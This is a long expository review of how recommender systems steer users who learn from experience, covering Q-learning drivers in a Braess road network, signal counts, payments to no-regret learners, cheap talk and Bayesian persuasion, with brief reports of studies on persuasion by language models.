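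Copied rows are a realistic worry when the signals are meaningless. A driver who sees a purple dot in a navigation app for the first time has no reason to drive differently because of it, so the new row starts as a copy of the driver's general beliefs about the routes and favours the usual one. Carissimo and colleagues simulate a case like this, in which every entry starts at −2. Their learners break ties by taking the first action listed, so until experience makes the rows differ, every signal leads to the same route and the steering potential is 1/3 for any *m*.

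Drivers, however, understand a message such as "accident on route A" before they have any experience of the app, so it can produce a new response the first time it appears. Full Support is therefore more plausible for recommendations whose meaning users already know, although these are also the ones that can be false.

### Users who finish learning

Carissimo and colleagues observe that learners whose behaviour has settled may act the same way whatever signal they receive. The derivation below goes beyond their theorems to show when this happens and how it affects steering potential.

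Suppose each action has a fixed average payoff that does not depend on the signal. For example, Route A takes 30 minutes on average whether the app shows red or blue. Suppose also that the user keeps seeing every signal and keeps trying every action now and then after each one, and that each entry in the table is the average payoff the user has received from that action after that signal.

By the law of large numbers, each route's entry in every row approaches that route's true average. All the rows therefore converge to the same list of numbers, and if one route is best on average, it ends up as the best entry in every row. The reachable set then contains one action, and the steering potential is 1/*k*. With three routes that is 33%, however many signals the app has, including the ten that once gave an expected reach of 98%.

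The result holds only if the entries settle. With the fixed learning rate in the simulations, each new trip changes them. If travel times vary by chance, a few bad trips can temporarily push the best route below another one in some row. With more rows, this is more likely to happen in at least one of them, so the logic of (1 − *p*)^*m* applies again on a smaller scale. Steering potential falls to exactly 1/*k* only if travel times don't vary or the learning rate shrinks with experience.

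A larger *m* also slows the process, because it spreads the same number of trips over more rows. Suppose that an app uses its signals equally often, and that a driver chooses among three routes at random on 10% of trips. In any one row, the driver will try a given route other than the current favourite about once every 30*m* trips. In the worked example near the start, a better route took nine tries to overtake the driver's favourite. At that pace, correcting one mistaken row takes about 270*m* trips, which is 810 trips with three signals and 25,110 with 93. Someone who makes 500 trips a year would need about a year and a half with three signals and about 50 years with 93.

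The recommender can extend this further by withholding signals, since a row changes only if the user sees it. Carissimo and colleagues mention a grim interpretation of their results, in which a large recommendation space works by confusing users. The derivation supports that interpretation for uninformative signals, because the extra signals contain no information about the roads and keep the driver from learning which route is best.

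Lin and Chen (2024) reach a compatible result by a more general method in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*. They measure a learner's regret, which is how much more the learner would have earned over *T* rounds by following the best fixed rule for responding to each signal. A learner who treats every signal as a separate problem can keep total regret within a constant multiple of √(*kmT*), and average regret per round within a constant multiple of √(*km*/*T*). A learner with 31 times as many signals therefore needs 31 times as many rounds for the same guarantee.

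Lin and Chen also limit what the sender of the signals can gain from careful learners, meaning users who in the long run could not have done noticeably better by following any rule of the form "whenever I saw red and took A, I should have taken B". The sender's average payoff can exceed what it would get from a fully informed user by at most a multiple of *k*√(*m*/*T*). Moving from three signals to 93 multiplies this limit by 5.6, and playing for 31 times as many rounds brings it back down. The limit does not apply to learners who simply favour whatever has worked best on average so far. Lin and Chen give an example in which a sender that changes its strategy over time gains significantly more from such a learner than from a fully informed one.

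### When the signal affects the payoff

The drop to 1/*k* depends on the signals carrying no information. If an app shows red only when route A is jammed, A is slower after red. A driver who has finished learning will avoid A after red and take it after blue, so the app can still lead the driver to either route. The app can keep this influence indefinitely, but only by sending signals that the driver benefits from following.

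People seem to keep following advice of this kind. In *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games* (2022), participants repeatedly chose routes after receiving private recommendations from a policy designed so that they would benefit from following them. They also saw a rating based on earlier participants' experience with the recommendations. In the long run, their choices were highly consistent with the advice.

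A signal that starts out meaningless can also come to affect payoffs because other people respond to it. If most drivers take route A when the signal is red, red predicts a jam on A, and it makes sense for everyone else to respond to it. Economists call such signals sunspots. Duffy and Fisher (2005), in *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, showed that irrelevant random signals could move prices in an experimental market if the traders shared an understanding of what the signals meant. The effect appeared every time in a market with a closed order book, but only occasionally in one where traders could watch bids and offers arrive. Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer, in *The Power of Sunspots*, found that conspicuous public signals readily changed behaviour in a coordination game. Private signals did too if they were similar enough across people, even though theory predicts that people should ignore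 them. An app that advises thousands of drivers at once may therefore have influence that, according to the derivation, it would not have over a single driver.

### How people respond to arbitrary signals

For a Q-learner, a recommendation can be a colour just as well as the name of a route. Duffy, Lai and Lim (2016), in *Coordination via correlation*, tested a similar idea on 214 students in Hong Kong. The students played in pairs, and each player chose X or Y. They earned money only if their choices matched, but one player preferred X and the other preferred Y. Before each of the 60 rounds, some pairs saw an announcement of "X" or "Y", some saw "@" or "#", and some saw nothing. Both players in a pair always saw the same announcement, so they could have used any of the signals to coordinate.

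Among players who met a randomly chosen partner each round, those who saw "X" or "Y" matched 91% of the time. Those who saw the symbols matched 58% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 55% for players who saw nothing. By the last ten rounds the gap had widened slightly, to 67% against 60%, and one group of six had worked out a perfect code. Players with a fixed partner often ignored the announcements and took turns instead. Without announcements, they matched 87% of the time.

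The task is harder than learning a colour code alone, because two people have to interpret the symbols the same way. Even so, the result is evidence against treating an app's meaningless signals as equivalent to named routes. Sixty rounds were not enough for most groups to make full use of two symbols, and 93 symbols would presumably take much longer.

Other experiments suggest that people attach value to things they know are irrelevant. Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, asked participants to choose between two coloured options that paid out coins at different rates. The options appeared on the left or right at random. Participants knew that the side made no difference, and had to pass a quiz on the instructions before starting. Still, they were about 4% more likely to choose a side again after winning on it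 than after not winning, even when two different colours were on offer. The habit persisted through three days of practice. It also appeared when the experimenters made location matter and colour irrelevant.

Ben-Artzi and colleagues provide some support for the assumption that users learn from arbitrary signals, and a reason to doubt that real users ever reach the uniform table in the derivation. But the effect they found shifted people's choices only slightly, while a signal in the Q-learning model can switch a choice completely. The irrelevant feature was also part of the options themselves, and a coloured dot that appears before the choice may be easier to ignore.

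### More items, more presentations and free text

The theorems do not cover every way a company can enlarge its recommendation space. Both hold the action set fixed, so they do not apply to a shop that adds products. Suppose a shop sells ten kettles and can get a customer to buy any of them by recommending it, so its steering potential is 100%. It then adds ten more, of which the customer would buy only five on a recommendation. The reachable set grows from ten kettles to fifteen, but the steering potential falls to 75%. If instead one of the new kettles is so good that the customer will buy it whatever the shop recommends, the reachable set shrinks from ten kettles to one.

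New ways to present the same items match the theorems most closely, because *m* rises while *k* stays the same. Increasing Reachability applies as long as the new presentations don't change how users read the old ones. It is doubtful that Global Reachability applies, because users' responses to different presentations of the same item are unlikely to be independent. A driver who ignores "Take C, the fastest route" will probably ignore "Take C, the most popular route" too. The navigation app with 72 recommendations for three routes may therefore give its designer much less influence over drivers than the formula would predict for 72 independent draws.

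Free text makes the number of possible recommendations practically endless. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 different strings of 100 words, though most are nonsense. The logic of Increasing Reachability still applies to a user with fixed responses, because allowing more messages doesn't remove the old ones. But the derivation about finished learners does not transfer directly, because most messages appear only once and a user cannot learn a separate row for each. People respond to what the words mean and apply what they learned from similar messages. They may also learn something more general, such as that this chatbot praises every hotel. A chatbot's designer can use a model to search for wording that suits the designer's purpose instead of relying on random draws.

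### Tests with more messages

A direct test would give similar people advice from recommenders that differ only in *m* and compare what each recommender could get people to do. The human studies described here did not run this test. Duffy and colleagues kept the number of messages at two and noted that a more general test would need a larger set of messages.

The nearest experiment is on political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had language models argue for a position in conversations with UK adults. In some conversations the model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. In others the model sent its reply without this selection. With two open-source models, selection moved opinions a further 2.32 percentage points towards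 the model's position. With three closed models from OpenAI, it made no detectable difference (−0.08 points). In a later study of closed models, with 20 candidates per turn, it added 0.80 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the closed models gained less because their replies were more alike, which left less to choose between. Simple statistics are consistent with this. If the effects of possible messages follow a bell curve, the best of 12 is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 20 is 1.87 above it, so eight extra messages add only about a quarter of a standard deviation. If all the messages work equally well, the standard deviation is zero and extra messages add nothing.

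The advertisements that Hewitt and colleagues studied show how much variation between messages can matter. In the 2018 races below presidential level, the average advertisement shifted voting intentions by 2.3 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A campaign that could identify the best of ten would expect a shift of about 4.6 points, a gain of 2.3 over the average. In the 2020 presidential race, the average was 0.8 and the standard deviation 0.3, so the best of ten would give about 1.3 points, a gain of about 0.5. These figures assume that the advertisements' effects follow a bell curve and that testing is perfect, so real gains would be smaller.

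The experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues did not test the effect of *m*. The models could already have written any of the candidate replies, so the recommendation space was the same with and without selection. Selection changed how much of that space the system searched before replying and how well it could predict the result. The experiment also measured an average shift in opinion, whereas the theorems concern whether a user can be led to a particular action at all.

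Giving each person a different message does not necessarily increase influence. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, GPT-4 wrote political messages tailored to each reader's characteristics. On average, these were no more persuasive than a single message written to work best for everyone. If most readers respond to the same arguments, one good message can be nearly as persuasive as a large collection of tailored ones.

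## Steering users who learn from experience

Each trip changes an entry in a learner's table, so a recommendation affects both what the learner does today and what the recommender can get the learner to do tomorrow. Carissimo and colleagues designed an algorithm that uses both effects and tested it on simulated drivers in a road network where selfish choices make everyone slower.

### The Braess network

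The network has an upper and a lower route between the same two points. Each route has a wide road, which always takes 1 unit of time, and a narrow road, whose delay equals the share of all drivers using it. The narrow road comes first on the upper route and last on the lower one. A shortcut that takes no time joins the routes in the middle, so a driver can take only the two narrow roads.

Call the three options Up, Down and Cross. If *N* drivers are on the road and *n*ᵤ, *n*𝒹 and *n*𝒸 of them take each option, the delays are:

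- Up: 1 + (*n*ᵤ + *n*𝒸)/*N*
- Down: 1 + (*n*𝒹 + *n*𝒸)/*N*
- Cross: (*n*ᵤ + *n*𝒸)/*N* + (*n*𝒹 + *n*𝒸)/*N*

Cross replaces Up's wide road, which always takes 1, with a narrow road that never takes more than 1. Cross is therefore never slower than Up, and by the same reasoning never slower than Down, so drivers who care only about their own time gradually switch to it. When all of them take it, each narrow road carries everyone and the trip takes 1 + 1 = 2. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no driver can do better by changing route alone. A driver who goes back to Up, for example, still shares the first road with everyone else and then spends 1 on the wide road.

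If half the drivers took Up and half took Down, every trip would take 1.5. Selfish drivers would settle on that split if the shortcut were closed, so opening it makes everyone's trip a third longer. In any network whose delays rise linearly with traffic, selfish driving makes the average trip at most a third longer than the best choice of routes would.

When a share *c* of drivers crosses and the rest divide evenly, the average delay works out at 1.5 + *c*²/2.

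| Share taking Cross | Delay on Up or Down | Delay on Cross | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 | 1.00 (for a lone driver) | 1.50 |
| 20% | 1.60 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| 50% | 1.75 | 1.50 | 1.625 |
| 80% | 1.90 | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A recommender can allow some drivers to take the Cross shortcut, since average travel time rises by only 0.02 when 20% of them do. But the shortcut becomes more tempting as fewer drivers use it. At the ideal split, a driver who switches to Cross saves half a unit of time.

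### How a signal changes a belief

Suppose 80% of drivers are crossing, so that Cross takes 1.8 and Up takes 1.9, and one driver has this invented table.

| Signal | Up | Down | Cross | Driver takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | −1.60 | −1.70 | −1.55 | Cross |
| Blue | −1.80 | −1.75 | −1.70 | Cross |

This driver will take the shortcut today after either signal, but the recommender can choose which of the driver's estimates the trip will lower. With a learning rate of 0.1, crossing after blue lowers the blue entry by 0.01. Crossing after red lowers the red entry by 0.025, because that entry starts higher. After three trips on red, the red entry for Cross is about −1.62, below the −1.60 for Up, so the driver now takes Up after red. Carissimo and colleagues call this negative reinforcement. To encourage a route, the recommender can use positive reinforcement, which means choosing the signal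 whose entry the trip will raise the most.

The gain is easily lost. On the next red trip, the driver takes Up and arrives after 1.9, which lowers the entry for Up to −1.63, so the driver chooses Cross on red again. But a row keeps its values while the driver doesn't see its signal. A recommender with many signals can therefore keep several rows that still favour Up in reserve, use one, and switch to another while the first recovers or goes unused. This probably accounts for much of the benefit of the extra signals.

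### The algorithm step by step

Before each round, the algorithm reads every driver's table and notes the favourite route in each row. For example, it might find that 20 of 100 drivers will cross whatever they see. Of the other 80, it can lead 30 to Up but not Down, 30 to Down but not Up, and 20 to either.

It then estimates how long each route will take. It treats drivers with only one possible response as fixed, finds the best way to distribute the others, and uses the delays that would result. Here the best distribution is 40 on Up and 40 on Down alongside the 20 who cross, which gives delays of 1.6, 1.6 and 1.2. These estimates are optimistic because they assume the algorithm achieves this distribution. For every driver and signal, the algorithm compares the estimated result with the entry the driver would rely on to predict how far that entry would move.

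The algorithm then assigns signals. It compares the number of drivers it could send to each route with the number in the target split, and gives priority to the route that most needs drivers. Flexible drivers fill the gaps, in this case ten on each side. When a route has enough drivers, the algorithm stops sending people there. If several signals would lead a driver to the same route, the algorithm uses the predicted change in belief to choose which one to show.

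The 20 remaining drivers will take Cross whatever signal they get, so their signals can't improve today's traffic. The algorithm uses those signals to prepare for later rounds. In the three-signal version, it sends each of these drivers the signal that will most worsen their opinion of Cross, and it sends drivers on Up and Down the signals that will most improve their opinion of those routes.

The recommender's success makes this last step harder, because the shortcut gets faster as fewer drivers cross. With only 20 drivers crossing, the shortcut takes 1.2, so an entry of −1.55 for Cross would rise to about −1.52. In every row where crossing used to turn out worse than the entry predicted, it now turns out better, so the recommender can only choose the row where the entry rises least.

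### Why a constant recommendation has no effect

A driver who sees red every day uses and revises only the red row, and so learns exactly as someone without recommendations would. The same is true of a driver who always sees blue, provided that both drivers start with the same values. If the rows start out different, a permanent signal selects the driver's initial beliefs but has no further influence.

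A fixed rule, such as "show red when route A is jammed", can still produce a signal that changes from round to round. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. Lin and Chen prove that a sender with a well-chosen fixed rule can do almost as well against such a learner as against a user who knows the rule and responds perfectly.

How long the recommender must keep varying its signals depends on the target. Carissimo and colleagues also simulated 100 learners in the network without the shortcut, where the even split is an equilibrium. The learners started with equal values for both routes and broke ties in favour of Up. With constant signals, they all took Up and then all took Down. Varying the signals broke this pattern in two rounds. In the first, everyone saw the same signal, took Up and met a delay of 2, which lowered the value of Up for that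 signal only. In the second, half of them saw that signal again and took Down, while the other half saw the other signal and took Up. Every trip then took 1.5, and the recommender could leave its signals unchanged. In the Braess network, the ideal split is not stable, because anyone who tries the shortcut finds that it takes about 1.0.

### What happened in the simulations

The main experiments used 100 to 900 learners and 3 to 93 signals. Carissimo and colleagues ran every setting 40 times, for 10,000 steps each time. The learners experimented often at first and gradually stopped. Other groups received random signals or no recommendations.

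Random signals gave the worst results at every population size, and with three of them the drivers ended up at the Nash equilibrium. With three signals from the algorithm, drivers ended up about where they did without recommendations, only slightly sooner. With 93 signals from the algorithm, the average delay came very close to the optimum of 1.5. As in the earlier calculations, a large recommendation space helps only a recommender that can choose well among the signals.

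Without recommendations, Q-learning drivers did not all end up on the shortcut. Their average delay settled between 1.5 and 2, so the recommender contributed less than a comparison with fully selfish, fully informed drivers would imply.

The drivers' final beliefs matter as much as their delays. Carissimo and colleagues write that steering in this network amounts to "tricking" learners into thinking Cross is worse than it is. If a driver takes Up at the ideal split and their entry for Cross has stood at −1.8 since a congested day, they would have to try Cross five times at its true delay of 1.0 before its entry rose above the −1.5 for Up. But experimentation fades to zero in these runs, so a driver who stops too early keeps the false belief for good. The near-optimal result may depend on these lasting false beliefs, and real commuters who hear of an empty shortcut would presumably try it.

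### Recommendations that users have learned to ignore

When the signals name routes, a recommendation matches if it names the route the driver will take. "Take Up" matches for a driver whose best entry in that row is Up. Carissimo and colleagues treat matching as a measure of trust, because it means the driver has learned to follow the advice. They define a recommendation as manipulative if the recommender knows it doesn't match when giving it, for example by telling a driver to take Up because that driver will respond by taking Down.

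For some drivers, no recommendation matches the route they then take. With one of the starting tables, every driver takes Down on hearing "Take Up", Cross on hearing "Take Down", and Up on hearing "Take Cross". Any recommendation to such a driver is manipulative by this definition, although it may lead to experiences that later restore the driver's trust.

To study how avoiding such advice affects delays, Carissimo and colleagues compared the standard algorithm with a version that gives a matching recommendation whenever one exists, using 100 learners and three named routes. When the learners began by trusting the advice, the standard algorithm produced the shortest delays, while the other version increased matching but lengthened delays. This trade-off arises because a recommender that rules out some of its signals may rule out the one that would have helped traffic most.

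The trade-off did not appear everywhere. When drivers began with the table in which nothing matches and experimented on more than 8% of trips, the matching version had both the shortest delays and more matching. In theory, an extra restriction can't improve on the best possible policy, but the standard algorithm uses rules of thumb and can fall short of it. Carissimo and colleagues therefore claim only that some systems have an unavoidable trade-off.

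The network without the shortcut shows that the definition has little to do with harm. The recommender can start by telling everyone to take Up or everyone to take Down, and all the drivers take Up either way because of how they break ties. If the first message was "Take Up", drivers who later hear "Take Up" take Down and those who hear "Take Down" take Up, so every later recommendation is manipulative. If it was "Take Down", every later recommendation matches the route the driver takes. The traffic is the same in both cases, and every trip takes 1.5.

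The definition also misses advice that is harmful because people follow it. An app that told trusting drivers to take the shortcut could bring them all to a delay of 2 without making a manipulative recommendation. An app could also send trusting drivers past a shop that had paid for the traffic without making one. The definition also doesn't cover how a recommender builds a false belief. Once a driver wrongly thinks the shortcut is slow, "Take Up" matches that belief, and the recommendation counts as trustworthy because the earlier steering worked. Drivers are better off than if everyone crossed, which is relevant to whether the steering is excusable, but their belief is still false.

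Another problem is that the definition excludes the 93-signal recommender, which had the most control over traffic. Its signals are colours that name no route, so drivers can't disobey them. Accounts of manipulation based on hidden influence or indifference to reasons apply more easily to this recommender.

### What the recommender has to know

All these results come from simulated learners on three routes. Carissimo and colleagues defend the small network by arguing that Braess-like patterns occur in larger ones and that the number of drivers is the more important test of scale. The assumption that the recommender can read every table is harder to defend, since a navigation app can record which route a driver took but not how much better the driver thought it was than the alternatives.

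Researchers have begun to replace this assumption with estimates. The route recommender in *Iterative Recommendations based on Monte Carlo Sampling and Trust Estimation* (2025) estimates how much a driver trusts it and updates the estimate over repeated interactions. A single measure of trust gives much less information than a full table, but an app could plausibly infer it from past trips.

In *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games*, Alanqary, Baba and colleagues (2026) ask what a recommender can learn about people's preferences just from whether they follow its suggestions. If people who reject a suggestion always switch to their best option, some different sets of preferences produce the same behaviour, so the recommender can never tell them apart. If they sometimes switch to any option at least as good as the suggestion, the recommender can work out their preferences, except for differences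 of scale that don't affect behaviour.

The number of recommendations this takes grows with the number of combinations of actions. With 100 drivers and three routes, there are 3^100 combinations (about 5 × 10^47), so the guarantee is practical only for small groups. Alanqary and colleagues also assume that people know how the recommender generates its advice, and their recommender is designed to make suggestions that nobody has a reason to reject. For fully rational drivers in the Braess network, that means recommending the shortcut again.

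In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) study a player who tries to use its own moves to steer an opponent whose payoffs it doesn't know. They prove that this is impossible if the player knows only that the opponent is some kind of no-regret learner. The player needs to know more about either the opponent's goals or its method of learning.

The evidence from humans is more limited. In *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games*, 33 participants came to follow route advice consistently, each playing 100 rounds alone against simulated traffic. But the experimenters had told them to follow the advice more often when its displayed rating was higher, and paid a bonus for choosing as earlier participants had, so their compliance can't show how readily people learn to trust a recommender from experience alone. The advice was also in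 their interest, whereas a Braess recommender must keep each driver away from a faster route.

### Signals compared with payments

Leading learners with an extra signal is older than this algorithm. *Circumventing the price of anarchy* (2013) showed that players who treat broadcast information as one more input to their learning can often quickly reach a state about as good as the best Nash equilibrium. That would not help in the Braess network, where even the best equilibrium has an average delay of about 2. Carissimo and colleagues were instead trying to hold drivers at a point that is not an equilibrium.

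Most other research on steering lets the adviser pay users. A payment changes how good an action is for the user, while a signal changes what the user knows or which beliefs the user relies on. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a mediator that watches a repeated game, gives advice and pays the players. Suppose two friends each choose between an old and a new messaging app. Both get 5 if they both use the new one, a friend who uses it alone gets 0, and the old one is worth 2 regardless. They may stay on the old app for fear of switching alone. The mediator can promise 0.1 to anyone who switches, plus 2 if the other friend doesn't. Switching alone is now worth 2.1 and switching together is worth 5.1 to each friend, so the new app is better whatever the other friend does. Once both have switched, the mediator pays each friend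 only 0.1.

The payments can therefore shrink, but they can't stop. Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that any fixed total budget fails if the game goes on long enough, but that a total growing more slowly than the number of rounds is enough. In simple games the average payment falls in proportion to *T*^(−1/4), where *T* is the number of rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the target requires players to randomise, payments alone are not always enough, and the mediator may also need to give advice.

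These shrinking payments work because the target is an equilibrium, which the players will keep to once they reach it. The ideal split in the Braess network is not an equilibrium. Crossing saves a driver 0.5, so the recommender would have to pay each driver on Up or Down the equivalent of at least 0.5 on every trip, indefinitely. That equals the whole saving from reducing everyone's delay from 2 to 1.5. A toll of the same size on the shortcut would create the same incentive and collect nothing once people stopped crossing. But tolls are harder on people with less money, and Carissimo and colleagues note that in practice road pricing has worked mainly by reducing driving, not by moving drivers to better routes.

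*A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) compares steering by signals with steering by payments. A mediator wants two players always to invest, and can send them signals about whether conditions are good or bad. As an invented example, suppose joint investment earns each player 3 in good conditions and loses each player 4 in bad ones, and the two conditions are equally likely. A player who invests after every signal loses 0.5 a round on average and would do better never to invest. No choice of signals changes that average, so signals alone can't make a no-regret learner invest every time. Payments that fade away can't either. The mediator has to keep paying, though an initial round of well-designed signals can help the players converge faster.

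This partly supports a conjecture by Carissimo and colleagues that payments can steer no-regret learners but recommendations can't. The conjecture holds for a target that leaves the user worse off on average. But recommendations can steer these learners when they carry useful information. For example, a no-regret learner will learn to invest after a reliable report of good conditions.

In the more recent *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption that the payer knows what people want. Their payer uses payments to find out. If a driver becomes indifferent between Up and Down when Down comes with a payment of 3, then Up is worth 3 more to the driver than Down. To find this point, the payer keeps adjusting its payments to minimise the learner's total reward. This pushes the payments towards the point of indifference, and their average reveals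 the differences in value between options. Raising the payment until the driver switches wouldn't work, because a learner is still reacting to last week's payments. Once the payer knows these differences, it can decide which behaviour is worth continuing to pay for. In the long run, it does as well as if it had known everyone's preferences from the start.

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extends this to games with several stages, where the mediator sees only the outcome of each round. Over *T* rounds, the share that miss the target still falls in proportion to *T*^(−1/4), but average payments fall only as *T*^(−1/8), so halving the payments takes 256 times as many rounds.

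Their method also uses a large set of signals, but for a different purpose. Each time the mediator tests a new payment, it shows the player a new "context" so that the player starts learning afresh and reactions to old payments don't distort the test. A context works like a new row in a Q-learner's table, and the number required grows with the size of the game and the precision the mediator wants. Software agents can keep separate records for each context, but a person who learned to expect a payment in one context would probably carry some of that expectation over to the next.

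## Users who know the recommender has its own aims

Unlike the simulated drivers in the Braess network, people who know that a recommender has its own aims may well ask why it sent one signal and not another. Their suspicion limits what its advice can achieve, and how much depends on what they know about the recommender and whether it can commit to a policy.

### Full control over a fixed response

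Xu and Dean start with a user who does not suspect that the algorithm has its own aims. They say an algorithm has full control over a decision if some recommendation would lead the user to make the decision that best meets the algorithm's objective. If the user follows a fixed response rule, the algorithm has full control exactly when that decision is in the rule's range, which is the set of decisions the user would make across all possible recommendations.

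Their loan manager, introduced earlier, in effect acts on the square root of the reported odds. A truthful report of 0.8, or 4 to 1, therefore leads to a decision at 2 to 1, or 0.67, and the algorithm has to report 16 to 1, or 0.94, to get a decision that fits 0.8. Reports of 0 and 1 lead to decisions of 0 and 1, and the decision rises smoothly in between, so the algorithm can get any decision in that range by choosing the right report. But no report will get a lenient sentence from a judge who considers only harsh sentences for that crime.

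This assumes that the algorithm can report any number. If the manager's screen shows only tenths, the algorithm has 11 possible reports and gets closest to 0.8 by reporting 0.9, which produces 0.75. With hundredths it has 101, and reporting 0.94 produces 0.798. The extra reports let the algorithm steer the manager more precisely, but they don't help with the judge, whose range excludes the target.

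The algorithm also has to know the response rule. Xu and Dean show that it can often learn the rule from a period in which it gave only truthful advice. Their loan example belongs to a family of rules that can be written as

decision odds = *L* × (reported odds)^*s*

where *L* is the manager's leniency towards applicants who look a certain way on paper, and *s* is the manager's sensitivity to the report. Suppose two applicants look identical to the manager, but the algorithm has more data and truthfully reports 0.5 for one and 0.8 for the other. The manager's decisions are 0.5 and 0.67. In the first case, reported odds of 1 led to decision odds of 1, so *L* is 1. In the second, reported odds of 4 led to decision odds of 2, so *s* is 0.5.

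Two cases are enough here because the manager is perfectly consistent and the algorithm already knows the form of the rule. A real manager would be less consistent, so the algorithm would need many more cases. It would also need varied applicants to learn how leniency depends on what the manager sees. Still, it never has to experiment with false reports. A company could run an honest advice service for a year, then use the records to steer its users.

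### When the user starts to correct the advice

Xu and Dean next suppose that the manager understands probabilities perfectly but wants to be more lenient than the algorithm's objective allows. The manager and the algorithm take turns, and each makes the best response to the other's last move. In the invented example below, the applicant's true chance of repayment is 0.8, and the manager wants to treat the odds as twice what they are.

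| Turn | Who adjusts | Reported chance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The manager doubles the odds in truthful reports | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 2 | The algorithm halves the odds before reporting | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 3 | The manager works this out and multiplies by 4 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 4 | The algorithm divides by 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 5 | The manager multiplies by 8 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 6 | The algorithm divides by 8 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

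The algorithm regains full control on every even turn and loses it on the next, while its reports drift towards zero. In the limit, it reports 0 for everyone who isn't certain to repay, and the manager takes any report above 0 to mean that repayment is certain, so the advice has lost nearly all its information.

With unlimited precision this takes forever, since the manager can always work backwards from the report to the truth. Rounding makes it happen much sooner. If the screen shows whole percentages, then after the algorithm's tenth adjustment the report is 0% for this applicant and everyone less likely to repay. Showing hundredths of a percent raises the number of possible reports from 101 to 10,001, but delays this only until the seventeenth adjustment.

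Both sides in this sequence look just one move ahead. Xu and Dean also don't explain how a manager would discover that the reports had changed, and a manager who never noticed would stay at turn 2.

### What an interested adviser can credibly say

If the user and the recommender anticipate each other from the start, they are playing what economists call cheap talk, a game in which anyone can send any message without penalty and no message is binding. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that an adviser in this position divides the possible facts into intervals and, in effect, reports only which interval the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, later found and corrected mistakes in the original proof, and the theorem stands. Xu and Dean adapt it to algorithms that advise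 people.

Suppose a booking site knows the quality of a resort, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A traveller decides what share of a holiday budget to spend there. The traveller does best if the share equals the quality, while the site does best if the share is 0.1 higher than the quality. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the share and its own ideal.

If the traveller believed exact reports, the site would add 0.1 to each, so the traveller would stop believing them. But the site can credibly say whether the quality is above or below 0.3. A traveller who hears "below" expects an average quality of 0.15 and spends that share, while one who hears "above" spends 0.65. When the quality is 0.3, the site's ideal share is 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so it has no preference between the messages. If the quality is lower, "above" would bring more spending than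 even the site wants, and its ideal is closer to 0.15. The site therefore does best by telling the truth, since its ideal is closer to 0.65 whenever the quality is above 0.3.

The same reasoning limits the number of messages. The site is indifferent at every boundary only if each interval is wider than the one below it by four times the gap between the two sides' ideals. With *N* intervals and a gap of *b*, those increases take up 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* of the scale, and this total must be less than 1.

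| Gap between the two ideals | Most messages that carry different information |
|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 22 |

When the gap is 0.1, a site with a million possible sentences can therefore tell this traveller no more than a site with two possible sentences. The wording doesn't matter, provided both sides understand which interval it stands for. When the gap is 0.25 or more, the traveller ignores everything the site says. This outcome, which economists call babbling, is also possible at any smaller gap, because a site has no reason to be informative if the traveller will ignore it.

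The traveller's suspicion leaves both sides worse off. With the two credible messages, the average loss is 0.041 for the site and 0.031 for the traveller, compared with 0.083 for the traveller with no advice. If the traveller knew the exact quality, the traveller's loss would fall to zero and the site's to 0.010. The site would therefore gain from a way to prove that it always told the truth.

### Advisers who commit to a policy

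Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, study an adviser who chooses in advance how its messages will depend on the facts and can't change this policy later. The user knows the policy. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge wants the correct verdict. Both initially think the defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty. The judge convicts if guilt seems at least as likely as innocence.

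The judge acquits everyone if there is no evidence, and convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty if the investigation always finds the truth. The prosecutor can win more convictions by committing to an investigation that returns a guilty finding for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Guilty defendants and wrongly accused ones then each make up 30% of all cases, so a guilty finding is right exactly half the time, which is enough for the judge to convict. The prosecutor wins 60% of cases even though the judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and knows exactly how the investigation works.

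The judge gains nothing from this investigation, because the verdicts are correct 70% of the time, the same as if the judge had acquitted everyone. Yet the judge is right to follow each finding, and nobody has lied about the policy. Hidden influence therefore can't explain what is troubling about the case, though indifference to the judge's reasons might.

The prosecutor needs only two messages because the judge has only two actions. Suppose a different investigation had three possible findings:

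| Finding | Share of cases | Chance of guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | 10% | 90% | Convict |
| Moderate evidence | 30% | 60% | Convict |
| Weak evidence | 60% | 5% | Acquit |

If the prosecutor replaced the first two findings with a single "convict" message, that message would be sent in 40% of cases, and the defendant would be guilty in 67.5% of those. The judge would still convict, so no verdict would change. An adviser can always merge messages that lead to the same action, because an action that is best after each of two messages is also best for someone who knows only that one of the two was sent. An adviser therefore never needs more messages than there are actions. An adviser also never needs more messages than there are possible states of the world.

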